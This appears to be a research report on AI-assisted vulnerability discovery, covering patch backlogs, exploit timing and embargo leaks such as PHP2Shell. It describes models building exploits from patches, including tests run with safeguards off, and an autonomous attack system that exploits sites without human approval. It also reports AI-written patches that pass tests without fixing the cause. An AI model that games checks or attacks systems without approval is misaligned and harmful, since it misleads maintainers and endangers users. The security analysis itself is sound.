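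Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. The maintainers no longer have to handle these flaws in secret, but attackers can now read about them before there is a fix.

### A queue that a longer window cannot clear

Suppose a project receives ten reports of real flaws a week and can publish six fixes, so its backlog grows by four flaws a week. At the end of a 26-week defender-first window, the maintainers have fixed 156 flaws and 104 are waiting. Doubling the window to 52 weeks doubles both numbers, so the public gets the model when 208 known flaws have no patch.

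If the maintainers fix flaws in the order they are reported, a flaw reported in week 26 waits about 17 weeks for its fix. Fixes start to miss a 90-day deadline for flaws reported in about week 20, and a 30-day deadline for those reported in week seven.

The backlog will clear only if fewer reports arrive or the maintainers publish more fixes. If the scans stop in week 26, the maintainers catch up about 17 weeks later. If the scans continue and the maintainers double their output to 12 fixes a week, they need another year. A program has a limited number of old flaws, so reports should eventually slow down, but new code and better models keep leading to new ones.

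The maintainers can also fix the worst flaws first. If five of the ten flaws reported each week are serious, the maintainers can fix those five and one minor flaw, so only minor flaws pile up. The early-access window then achieves most of its purpose even though the backlog is still growing.

This works only if the severity ratings are right. Among ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. If the invented project trusted ratings like Claude's, it would treat about nine reports a week as urgent but fix only six, so some dangerous flaws would wait behind less serious ones.

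Anthropic's real figures resemble the invented queue. Between 22 May and 2 November, its count of reported flaws grew by about 149 a week and its count of patches by about 23. The number of reported flaws without a patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, and patching them all at 23 a week would take almost four years. This estimate somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some reports are wrong and maintainers will decline to act on others. The reports are also split among 680 projects, with an average of seven or eight each, and some projects may have finished theirs while others have barely started.

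### Companies that fix their own code

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6, an older Claude model. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026).

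These companies have paid engineers who know the code and can release a fix without anyone else's agreement. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* describes how its scanning system shows findings to engineers in the tools they already use to review code. Each finding gets an owner, a proposed change and a fix, like any other piece of work. Volunteers who learn about a flaw from a stranger have to organise all of this themselves.

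Companies can fix flaws quickly even with a model that anyone can use. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic's open-source programme, which used the restricted model, had led to 97 patches by about the same date. Anthropic says the customers were faster largely because they were fixing their own code. The flaws may also have been easier to fix, and a company can change its own website without preparing a public release. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though such an "issue" may be much smaller than a flaw in a widely used library.

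The company figures are totals, so they don't show how long fixes took or how much early access helped. Microsoft's system, for instance, combines several models, and some of its 1,400 fixes would have happened without a restricted model.

### Patches written by AI

Maintainers might keep up if models could also write the patches. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many of the company's partners use Mythos Preview to do this. When Anthropic reports a flaw to open-source maintainers, it includes a candidate patch if it has one.

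There is little evidence on how often these patches are good enough. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six recent, complex and high-impact flaws. The model had a single attempt in some runs, could revise its patch after feedback from a checking tool in others, and explored the code freely in others. They also varied the instructions and sometimes gave the model incomplete or wrong information, as a hurried developer might. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did.

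Both models had a low success rate. They often closed some routes to the flaw and left others open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Some patches subtly changed how the program behaved. The authors conclude that a highly automated system is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, hide a flaw or add a new one than to fix the original. Six difficult flaws are too few to support that conclusion about patching in general. A missing length check like the one in the invented library is much easier to repair, and neither model was Mythos Preview. But the study shows that passing the tests is not enough reason to accept a patch.

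A partial fix can leave users worse off than no fix, because publishing it shows attackers where to look while the flaw is still open. Someone who knows the code therefore has to review each patch, and maintainers have little time for that. Companies do accept AI-written fixes in large numbers. They have patched 2,100 flaws with Claude Security, with a person approving each fix, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic's dashboard does not include how many candidate patches open-source maintainers have used or had to correct.

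No one has published a comparison of fix times with and without AI-written patches either. These patches can save only part of the time, because a fix must also be reviewed and published. The invented library's maintainer received the report on day 13, finished the fix on day 30 and published it on day 45. A perfect patch attached to the report would have saved at most 17 of the 32 days between report and publication, minus the time needed to review it.

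### What outsiders can learn from the ledger

Each ledger entry begins as a hash, like those Anthropic published in April. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the description has not changed. Until then, a hash of a false alarm looks the same as a hash of a critical flaw. The hash also doesn't prove when the flaw was found, because the date beside it comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the hash. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that the company was asking people to trust figures they could not check.

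Anthropic's corrections can also change the counts. Poireault reports that Anthropic said in October it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. On 2 November its dashboard showed 3,225 reports sent directly, because Anthropic had found that many reports described the same flaws and had withdrawn others. Maintainers had already received the duplicate and withdrawn reports.

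The ledger covers only flaws in open-source projects that Anthropic reported itself. As Cornelißen points out, it leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products. It therefore misses much of the work that early access made possible, and makes the programme as a whole look less successful than it is. On the other hand, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

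The entries Anthropic has opened are the most useful for estimating fix time because they include dates. But they leave out many of the slowest cases, since Anthropic has not published the serious flaws that are past its 90-day deadline. It plans to publish them once their extra 30 days run out, in mid-December 2026.

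## Experiments and field data on how fast patches become exploits

A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was and confirms that machines without the patch are vulnerable. This spares them a search for unknown flaws, which can take weeks and find nothing. Suppliers usually also publish an advisory naming the kind of mistake and its severity. Keeping the source code secret only slows attackers down, because the supplier still has to send out the repaired program, and anyone can compare it with the old one.

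Xiao and colleagues give examples of how long attackers used to need to exploit a patched flaw. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in network equipment, took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, an incident-response company now owned by Google, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

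### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues tested how far a model can now get on its own in turning a patch into an exploit. Their Firefox test, which produced the one-hour exploit mentioned earlier, used 18 patches to the browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the programs inside web pages. The model got the changed lines, a severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but not the advisory, the original bug report or the maintainers' test for the flaw. The Windows test used 21 patches to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The model had Microsoft's advisory but no source code, so it had to work from the compiled program.

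Each model first had to crash the vulnerable version, to show that it had found the flaw and could trigger it. It then had to build a working exploit. For Firefox, that meant reading a secret file that the engine should not be able to reach, and for Windows, it meant giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. Each model had three attempts per flaw.

| | Firefox engine | Windows kernel |
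|---|---|---|
| Patches tried | 18 | 21 |
| Crashes, Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Crashes, Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Exploits, Mythos Preview | 8 (44%) | 8 (38%) |
| Exploits, Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview took roughly 12 hours to produce the eight Firefox exploits. On Windows, it produced 18 crashes in under six hours for about $2,200, and eight exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. SecurityWeek reports that it finished all eight Windows exploits within 18 hours, while Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) gives 5.7 hours for the longest. Both can be right if the slowest single exploit took 5.7 hours and all eight took 18 hours in total. Either way, the exploits would have been ready before most PCs had the patches. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces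 a restart only on day 11.

Some test conditions made the attacker's job easier. The Firefox engine ran by itself, whereas in the full browser an attacker who takes over the engine usually needs another flaw to escape the isolated process around it. The Windows attacker already had an account on the machine, and the researchers had set the machine to crash as soon as a memory error occurred, which gave the model clear feedback, though Windows' built-in kernel protections stayed on. Opus 4.8 and the other public models ran with their safeguards off, so an ordinary customer would have had more trouble. The times are the fastest of three attempts, and the tests did not cover the rest of an attack, such as choosing targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

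Even with this help, Mythos Preview failed to build an exploit from more than half of the patches. But it was much more dependable than the older models. In 50 attempts to trigger a crash with each of the 18 Firefox flaws, it succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on one.

### Attacks on patched flaws in 2026

Real attacks have begun within days of a flaw's disclosure. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of its disclosure in February, and five more groups within seven. A defender's AI had found the flaw, but after its disclosure attackers exploited it before many users had patched. A defender-first programme has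 to worry about the same outcome. These attacks came two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The case of the print-management company PaperCut in late August was worse, because attackers were using two flaws in its software before anyone disclosed them. Within a day of the disclosure, researchers at the security company Huntress and elsewhere had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, a separate campaign hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits that language models had written, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*.

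Riley mainly describes exploit_agent, a system that Google's threat researchers found on a server its operator had left exposed. It continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, drafts an exploit when it finds a likely flaw, and runs the exploit without human approval. Two months earlier, Google had written that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system in use. Stolen data on the server suggests that the operator was breaking into real websites, mostly French ones. But the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the break-ins may not have used exploits developed from patches.

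Google's researchers suspect that attackers gain more from using AI to analyze patches than from using it to look for zero-days, and their counts fit this. Markovic reports 127 exploited flaws for 2025, with an average of eight zero-days a month, and 141 for January to August 2026, with 11 a month. If the totals include the zero-days, the number of exploited n-days rose from about 31 in twelve months to about 53 in eight. The monthly rate for n-days would then have risen to about two and a half times its 2025 level, while the rate for zero-days rose by a little over a third.

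### What the averages measure

Security companies' published averages for the time to exploit differ by months. Mandiant's average is in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Microsoft's is in *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026), VulnCheck's is in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), and Rapid7's is in its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*. TechTarget's *News brief* quotes an average from Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company.

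| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, from Kutscher | Patch | First attack | Mean of −7 days |
| Microsoft, from Blake | Discovery | Exploit ready for use | Median under 1 day |
| Rapid7 | Disclosure | Listing by CISA | Median 5 days, mean 28.5 |
| Flashpoint, from TechTarget | Disclosure | Use in attacks | Average of 44 days |
| VulnCheck, from Garrity | Entry in the public catalogue | First evidence of attack | Median 120 days |

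All the figures except Microsoft's are for 2025. Microsoft's is the least useful for planning an early-access window because it measures time from discovery, which may come long before a patch, and the period it measures can end before anyone attacks.

Mandiant's average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and has since fallen to minus seven. Kutscher takes this to mean that attackers routinely strike before there is a patch, but a few very early attacks could also make the mean negative. If spies used one flaw for a year before its patch came out, and attackers exploited 21 others ten days after theirs, the mean would be about minus seven days, even though 21 of the 22 attacks came after the patch. The data may include such long spying campaigns, because Kutscher gives the figure while discussing spies who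 hide in routers and other network equipment. AI probably didn't cause the fall, since Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

VulnCheck also publishes the share of flaws attacked by the time they enter the public catalogue, a measure that a few extreme cases cannot distort. Its list of flaws known to have been used in attacks is much longer than CISA's. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, found that 28.96% of the 884 flaws added to the list in 2025 were first attacked on or before the day they entered the catalogue. Not all of these were zero-days. If a supplier releases a patch on Monday, attackers strike on Wednesday and the catalogue entry appears on Friday, the flaw counts as attacked before publication, although users had two days to install the patch. Garrity acknowledges in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge,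 Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that the order of events is more complex than the catalogue date implies.

The longer edition of the mid-year report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), gives the full spread of times:

| First known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
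| 32–365 days after | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |

VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days to 80 between these periods because flaws more than a year old made up less of the total. The share of flaws attacked by day 31 hardly changed, from 38.0% to 38.6%. The median could have fallen without attackers working any faster, since the number of newly published flaws rose by 45% in half a year and gave them more recent ones to choose from.

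The second row, which covers the month after publication, is the most worrying for a defender-first window because many organisations are still installing the patch then. Attackers began exploiting 80 flaws during that month in all of 2025 and 75 in just half of 2026, so the rate nearly doubled. Some of the increase may come from how VulnCheck dates the attacks, because a difference of one day can move a flaw from the first row to the second. But Google's separate count of n-days also suggests an increase.

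### A falling average without faster attackers

In a hypothetical first year, vendors patch 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit ten of them. Two of the ten are first attacked before their patches, by 20 and 10 days. The other eight are first attacked 5, 10, 20, 30, 45, 60, 160 and 300 days after their patches. The mean for all ten is 60 days after the patch.

In the second year, suppliers patch 2,000 flaws and attackers again use ten. Eight of the attacks come on the same days as before, from 20 days before the patch to 60 days after it. The two slowest drop out because attackers have newer flaws to work on. Investigators also uncover two spying campaigns that began 100 and 120 days before the patch. The mean is now eight days before the patch.

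Time to exploit has apparently fallen by 68 days, but attackers who worked from a patch were no faster than before. The share of flaws they used halved from 1% to 0.5%, and 1,990 of the 2,000 flaws were never attacked.

Patching still helps when the mean is negative. Six of the ten attacks in the second year began after the patch. An organisation that installed every patch within four days would have escaped all six. One that took 43 days, Verizon's median for KEV flaws, would have escaped two.

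### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers leave most real flaws alone too. The usual figure for the share they exploit is VulnCheck's 1.4% for the first half of 2026. Garrity divides the 495 flaws added to VulnCheck's list in those six months, whatever their age, by all the flaws published in the same period, which must be about 35,000. Since 148 of the 495 were more than a year old, the share of 2026's own flaws that attackers have exploited is lower. Attackers exploited about 200 of the flaws published in that half-year, or roughly 0.6%, within 31 days. Google's researchers, who count far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck, put the share for January to August at 0.23%. Both figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and both will grow as attackers exploit more of the year's flaws.

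Attackers have so far exploited flaws found by AI about as often as other flaws. Garrity traced 1,061 AI-found flaws and found evidence of attacks on 14, or 1.3%. Only one of those 14 was among the 126 catalogued flaws from Anthropic's programme. This may not last, because half of the flaws Google attributes to AI let an attacker run code on the machine remotely, compared with 26% of the rest, according to Markovic.

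An exploit's existence also does not mean that attackers will use it. VulnCheck (2026) counted exploits for 10,480 of the flaws catalogued in 2025, though some were AI-written code that did not work. Attackers were known to have used only about 420 of that year's flaws. So Mythos Preview's 16 exploits would not necessarily have led to 16 attacks.

Installing patches quickly still matters despite the low share. That share comes from a period when exploits for difficult flaws were expensive, and it could rise if a good one costs $2,000. Defenders also can't reliably tell which flaws attackers will exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group, whose patch an administrator following the ratings would have delayed.

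### The installation period

Anthropic's two tests allow a rough estimate of how much a restriction protects users after the patches are out. Attackers could have turned two of the 39 patches into exploits using Opus 4.8 with its safeguards off, and 16 using Mythos Preview. Restricting Mythos Preview would therefore have held back the other 14 exploits. If Anthropic had opened access to Mythos Preview on the day the last patch came out, users would have lost this protection before they could install the patches.

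Extra weeks of restriction will help little with some flaws. Attackers exploited the BeyondTrust flaw within four days using the tools they had in February, and exploit_agent already works through patches to web applications. For such flaws, only faster installation or a workaround helps. The restriction does more for flaws like those in the Windows kernel, where the public model built no exploits.

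Open-source projects face one more delay, because their fixes can be public before users have anything to install. The Firefox patches in Anthropic's test were public in Mozilla's source code for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

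## Case reports of embargoes that leaked or held

Attackers can now use a patch to develop an attack within hours, so suppliers try to have the patch ready everywhere when they publish it. This requires telling other companies about the flaw in advance and trusting them to keep it secret. The PHP project tried this in October 2026 with two flaws in its programming language, which about 70% of websites use. About a hundred companies knew about the flaws, and the information leaked two days early.

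### Ten weeks of secrecy about PHP2Shell

The two flaws are known together as PHP2Shell. In one, if a web request hit PHP's per-request memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid. In the other, PHP could keep using memory that belonged to an earlier request after a badly timed fatal error. Under the right conditions, an outsider could use either flaw to run code on the server without logging in.

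A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on one. Since nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, work on it stalled repeatedly for months.

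In the PHP2Shell case of 2026, early access worked as intended. The security company Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July through Patch the Planet. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes this as an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted cyber models. Calif reported a working attack on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August.

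The project planned to release the fix on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report. Full-time developers paid by the Foundation dropped their other work because the same mistake could occur in many places, and missing an instance would have required another emergency release.

They also had to tell many vendors. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, explains that the PHP project publishes only source code. Most users get PHP from a Linux distributor such as Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat, or from ready-made images on Docker Hub. Each of these suppliers had to build its own repaired version. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team did not know. Cloudflare and other firewall companies prepared rules to block attacks on sites that would be slow to patch. Nils Adermann, a board member of the Foundation, said the total was close to 100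 vendors.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the memory-limit flaw |
| 24 August | Wiz reports more ways to attack it |
| 12 October | The PHP project reserves public identifiers for both flaws |
| 16 October | A researcher tips off the software supplier Chainguard |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The identifiers appear online |
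| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes repaired software |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases its patches |
| 22 October | Original release date |

### How word got out

On 20 October a user of the Hacker News forum posted the identifiers. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the post said the flaws went back to PHP 5 and could let an attacker take over a server. The post contained no technical details and overstated the severity. *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the user later said they had not known about any embargo. If so, the identifiers had probably already spread beyond the people who had agreed to keep them secret.

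The Foundation responded by moving the release one day earlier. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the Foundation could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy way to install it.

Five hours after the forum post, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working against real targets. The company deleted it, but copies were already circulating. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, the Foundation thinks the video sped up other people's work on exploits.

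Chainguard, which supplies ready-built software, then deliberately broke the embargo by publishing its repaired version of PHP more than six hours before everyone else. Attackers could compare it with the old version while most users had no fix to install. In Barnes (2026), *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, the company's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, gives three reasons: Chainguard had found the flaw very easily, much of the news was already public, and other companies had seen attacks. He says disclosure guidelines allow an early release once there is evidence of attacks.

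Adermann replied that people had only been probing for the flaw and that nobody had confirmed a working exploit. Amazon's records support part of each account. Its decoys received several different exploits from about 02:00 on 21 October, hours before Chainguard's release, but Amazon could not tell whether any would have worked on a real system. The PHP team had reserved the right to publish early if there was "evidence of active exploitation". A clearer agreement would have said whether failed attempts counted. They probably shouldn't, because attackers make them all the time, but then recipients need somebody who can quickly judge whether an exploit works.

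### The attack attempt on 17 October

The attempt Amazon recorded came three days before the forum post. According to its statement in Tsai (2026), *PHP2Shell*, Amazon suspects a real attacker because the request came through a commercial anonymity service, but it does not know how the sender got the exploit. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, considers whether somebody stole the details or found the flaw independently.

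Rediscovery is plausible because several groups had already found the problem. Calif and OpenAI reported it on the same day, and Wiz followed within two weeks. The PHP developers had suspected it since 2024.

The timing points more towards a leak. The first known attempt came in the last five days of the planned 72-day embargo. If an outsider had been equally likely to make the first attempt on any day, the chance of it coming that late would have been about 7%. This is weak evidence, because it rests on a single attempt and models were improving throughout the period. The attempt may also have come from a security researcher testing the exploit through an anonymity service, although Amazon considers an attacker more likely.

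Chainguard's experience suggests an explanation somewhere between the two. Lorenc says one of the original researchers told the company on 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard gave a frontier AI model a basic prompt to look for serious flaws in PHP, and it found the same problem. The company received the full details only the next day, when it confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report. An attacker who heard the same rumour could have done this too. CERT/CC has warned that merely knowing which component is faulty can be enough to find the flaw, and that risk is much more serious when the search takes one night. Companies under an embargo now have to keep the name of the affected software secret as well.

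Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates are consistent with that, since Calif's report came more than two months before the first recorded attempt to exploit the flaws, but they don't prove it. Decoy servers mostly catch attackers who try many addresses, so they could miss somebody who used a valuable secret exploit on only a few chosen targets.

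### What site operators did

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, after the EU's computer emergency team had advised operators to consider isolating websites they could not patch immediately. This protected the sites but made them unavailable. Operators could do this only because they knew a patch was coming, so the leak also gave some of them useful warning.

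InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that other operators spent the day working out whether they even ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had installed. Large hosts had an easier time. DreamHost, for example, had patched its whole network by about the next day.

Operators could also turn off PHP's tracking of upload progress, which the official advisory listed as a partial defence. Before the release, a PHP developer had warned that only upgrading would fully solve the problem.

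Many servers will remain vulnerable for a long time. One analysis counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that the project no longer supports. The PHP team helped prepare fixes for some of those versions, but Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch, so another month of secrecy would not have helped their owners.

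### How much damage followed

GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts about 209,000 attempts to exploit PHP2Shell from 414 internet addresses between 21 and 28 October. Only two succeeded against the company's vulnerable decoy servers, both from the same address a week after the patch. Another researcher's decoys had recorded a successful attack a few days earlier.

The security company Dream found the worst known damage on 25 October. Attackers, apparently Chinese and using AI, had combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to take full control of 25 servers, some of them in a network linked to the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 firewalls in four countries, probably a slightly different count of the same campaign.

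Whittaker credits the embargo with preventing mass break-ins, but also thinks defenders were lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. The attack depends on reusing a particular slot in the server's memory. On a busy site, other visitors' requests keep changing which slots are in use, so an exploit that works on a quiet test machine often fails. As of late October, Wiz had still not seen a public exploit that worked against any target. Several exploits that circulated on social media worked only on specially altered copies of PHP.

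It is hard to say how much the leak contributed. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first suspicious request on its decoys to 21:57 on 20 October, two hours after Calif's video and about 16 hours before the patch. But no one has confirmed that an attack succeeded before the patch came out. The project's two years of indecision left users exposed for far longer than the day lost to the leak.

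### wp2shell, where the secret held

In July 2026 a researcher at the security company Searchlight found a flaw in WordPress that let outsiders run code on a website without logging in. Searchlight's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, did most of the work in about ten hours for $25. The embargo appears to have held, since there is no sign that anybody attacked the flaw before WordPress released its patch on 17 July.

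Searchlight withheld its technical description to give users the weekend to update, but other people published exploits within hours of the patch. Searchlight released the description once it saw that others had reproduced the attack. By 19 July there were reports of mass exploitation. WordPress had sent automatic updates to many sites, but millions were still vulnerable.

Mass attacks followed within two days in the WordPress case, even though the embargo held. The PHP embargo failed, yet only a few dozen victims were known a week later. An embargo protects users until the patch is released, but the harm after that depends more on how hard the flaw is to exploit and how quickly people update than on whether the embargo held.

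Searchlight told its customers about the flaw two days before the patch so they could put temporary protections in place. The company presents this as a benefit of its service, although it does not say how many customers acted on the warning. The early notice benefited only these paying customers, who couldn't fix WordPress for anyone else, and each customer who was told added to the risk of a leak.

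### SharePoint and a suspected partner leak

Microsoft shares details of upcoming patches with about 100 security companies through its Active Protections Program, so that their products can block attacks from the day a patch comes out. In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Dustin Childs of the contest's organiser, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, told The Register that companies in the program received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft published its first patches on 8 July and later dated the first attempted attacks to 7 July.

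The first attack coincided with the last notice, so a leak from the programme was an obvious suspicion, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating that possibility. Attackers could not have worked from a patch, because none existed yet, but they could have found the flaw themselves, because the contest had shown in May that SharePoint was open to such an attack.

Most of the harm came later, because the July patches were incomplete. From about 18 July, attackers got around them on a large scale, and the security company Eye Security found more than 400 compromised systems. Even if a partner did leak the original details, a better patch would probably have prevented much of this harm.

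In August 2025, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to companies in the programme from countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. Those companies would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch. Microsoft declined to discuss its investigation's findings, so the change shows that the company was worried about a leak but does not confirm that one occurred.

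Microsoft was able to prove a leak in 2012, after attack code for a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature appeared in public. The researcher who had reported the flaw recognised his own test data in the code, evidence that would not exist if only an idea had leaked. Microsoft traced the leak to a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech, and expelled the company.

### Meltdown, Spectre and the cost of a long embargo

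Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in how most modern processors guess which instructions they will need next. A program could use them to read data it should not have been able to access. Google's Project Zero told the chip makers in June 2017, and the companies agreed on a publication date of 9 January 2018, more than seven months later. Project Zero let its usual 90-day deadline pass because the fix required changes to processors, operating systems and cloud services.

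Linux developers had to make their part of the fix in public. They merged a large, urgent change to how the system handles memory, which slowed it somewhat, without giving a convincing reason. An engineer at the chip maker AMD then wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's processors did not need the change, and explained what they did differently. Outsiders began to work out the flaw, The Register published a story on 2 January, and the companies disclosed everything on 3 January.

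Defenders lost six days, and there were no known attacks at the time. The smaller cloud companies and operating-system projects that had been left out suffered most, because they had little or no time to prepare. The case also shows that an embargo can fail even when every recipient keeps quiet, if part of the repair has to be done in public.

### The five cases side by side

A third party published a Linux kernel flaw from May 2026 before its embargo ended. The flaw let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. Little can be learned from the case because *Third party broke kernel LPE embargo*, a short commentary by randomchaos, identifies neither the flaw nor the third party and gives no dates.

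| Case | Planned secrecy | Parties informed | Why secrecy ended | Time lost before the planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, 2026 | 72 days | About 100 vendors | Forum post, then a mistaken video and an early release | 2 days of secrecy; patch came 1 day early |
| SharePoint, 2025 | 53 days, the last 14 with partners | About 100 partners | Possibly a partner leak, possibly rediscovery | 1 day |
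| Meltdown and Spectre, 2018 | About 220 days | No published total | Public repair work and press reports | 6 days |
| Linux kernel, May 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | A third party published early | Not stated |
| wp2shell, 2026 | At most 16 days | WordPress, Searchlight and its customers | Planned release | None |

In the three leaks with known dates, defenders got most of the planned embargo period. This may be partly because more people learn about a flaw as the release gets closer, so leaks tend to happen late. A late leak is still harmful if it comes just before suppliers finish packaging the patch.

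### Rules that limit the length of an embargo

Communities that handle many secret flaws set short limits. Linux distributors coordinate through a private mailing list, whose rules allow at most 14 days between a report to the list and publication, with fewer than seven preferred. Members may share the details only with people who need them to prepare a fix. The Linux kernel's security team will normally hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Xen, whose software splits many cloud servers into virtual machines, gives its list of trusted recipients two weeks' notice before publication.

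Developers can meet these limits only because a small group prepares the fix first and waits to tell the distributors until they are needed. A limit that works well for the last stage of an embargo can therefore be much too short for the whole of it. The PHP project took 71 days from report to release. Under the 30-day limit that Anthropic will apply to serious flaws from January, the details would have been due for publication on 10 September, or on 24 September with the extra 14 days that Anthropic can grant. Both dates were weeks before there was a patch.

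### The arithmetic of sharing a secret

If each of n recipients leaks independently with probability p, the secret holds only if all of them keep it, which has a probability of (1 − p)^n. With a 1% chance of a leak from each recipient over the whole embargo, the results are:

| Recipients | Chance that the secret holds |
|---|---|
| 12 | 89% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 200 | 13% |

Even small leak risks add up when many recipients share a secret. With 100 recipients, about as many as knew of PHP2Shell, each would need a leak risk of about 0.1% for the secret to have a 90% chance of holding.

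Telling recipients later also lowers the risk of a leak. Suppose the 1% risk applies to each recipient over 72 days and is spread evenly. If 100 companies know from the start, the secret has a 37% chance of lasting. If five companies know for the first 58 days and all 100 know for the last 14, the chance rises to about 79%, and every company still has two weeks to prepare. This is the best argument for the distributors' 14-day limit.

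The assumption of independence is doubtful because recipients often share a chat channel or mailing list. If the entire 1% risk came from an intruder reading one shared channel, the secret would have a 99% chance of holding whether there were 12 recipients or 200. Such shared risks make the formula too pessimistic about large groups.

The formula is too optimistic for other reasons. Organisers usually add the most obvious and trusted recipients first, so later ones may be less careful. Each recipient is an organisation with many employees, and randomchaos points out that a support ticket or a draft article inside one company can expose the secret too. The formula also leaves out rediscovery, which can end an embargo however few people know.

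After a first leak, further leaks become more likely, and a small leak is more likely to grow into a large one. Lorenc said he released early partly because some of the news was already public. The formula treats a leaked identifier and a leaked exploit as the same event, although defenders can often still use the time between them.

### Why the known cases look worse than the average

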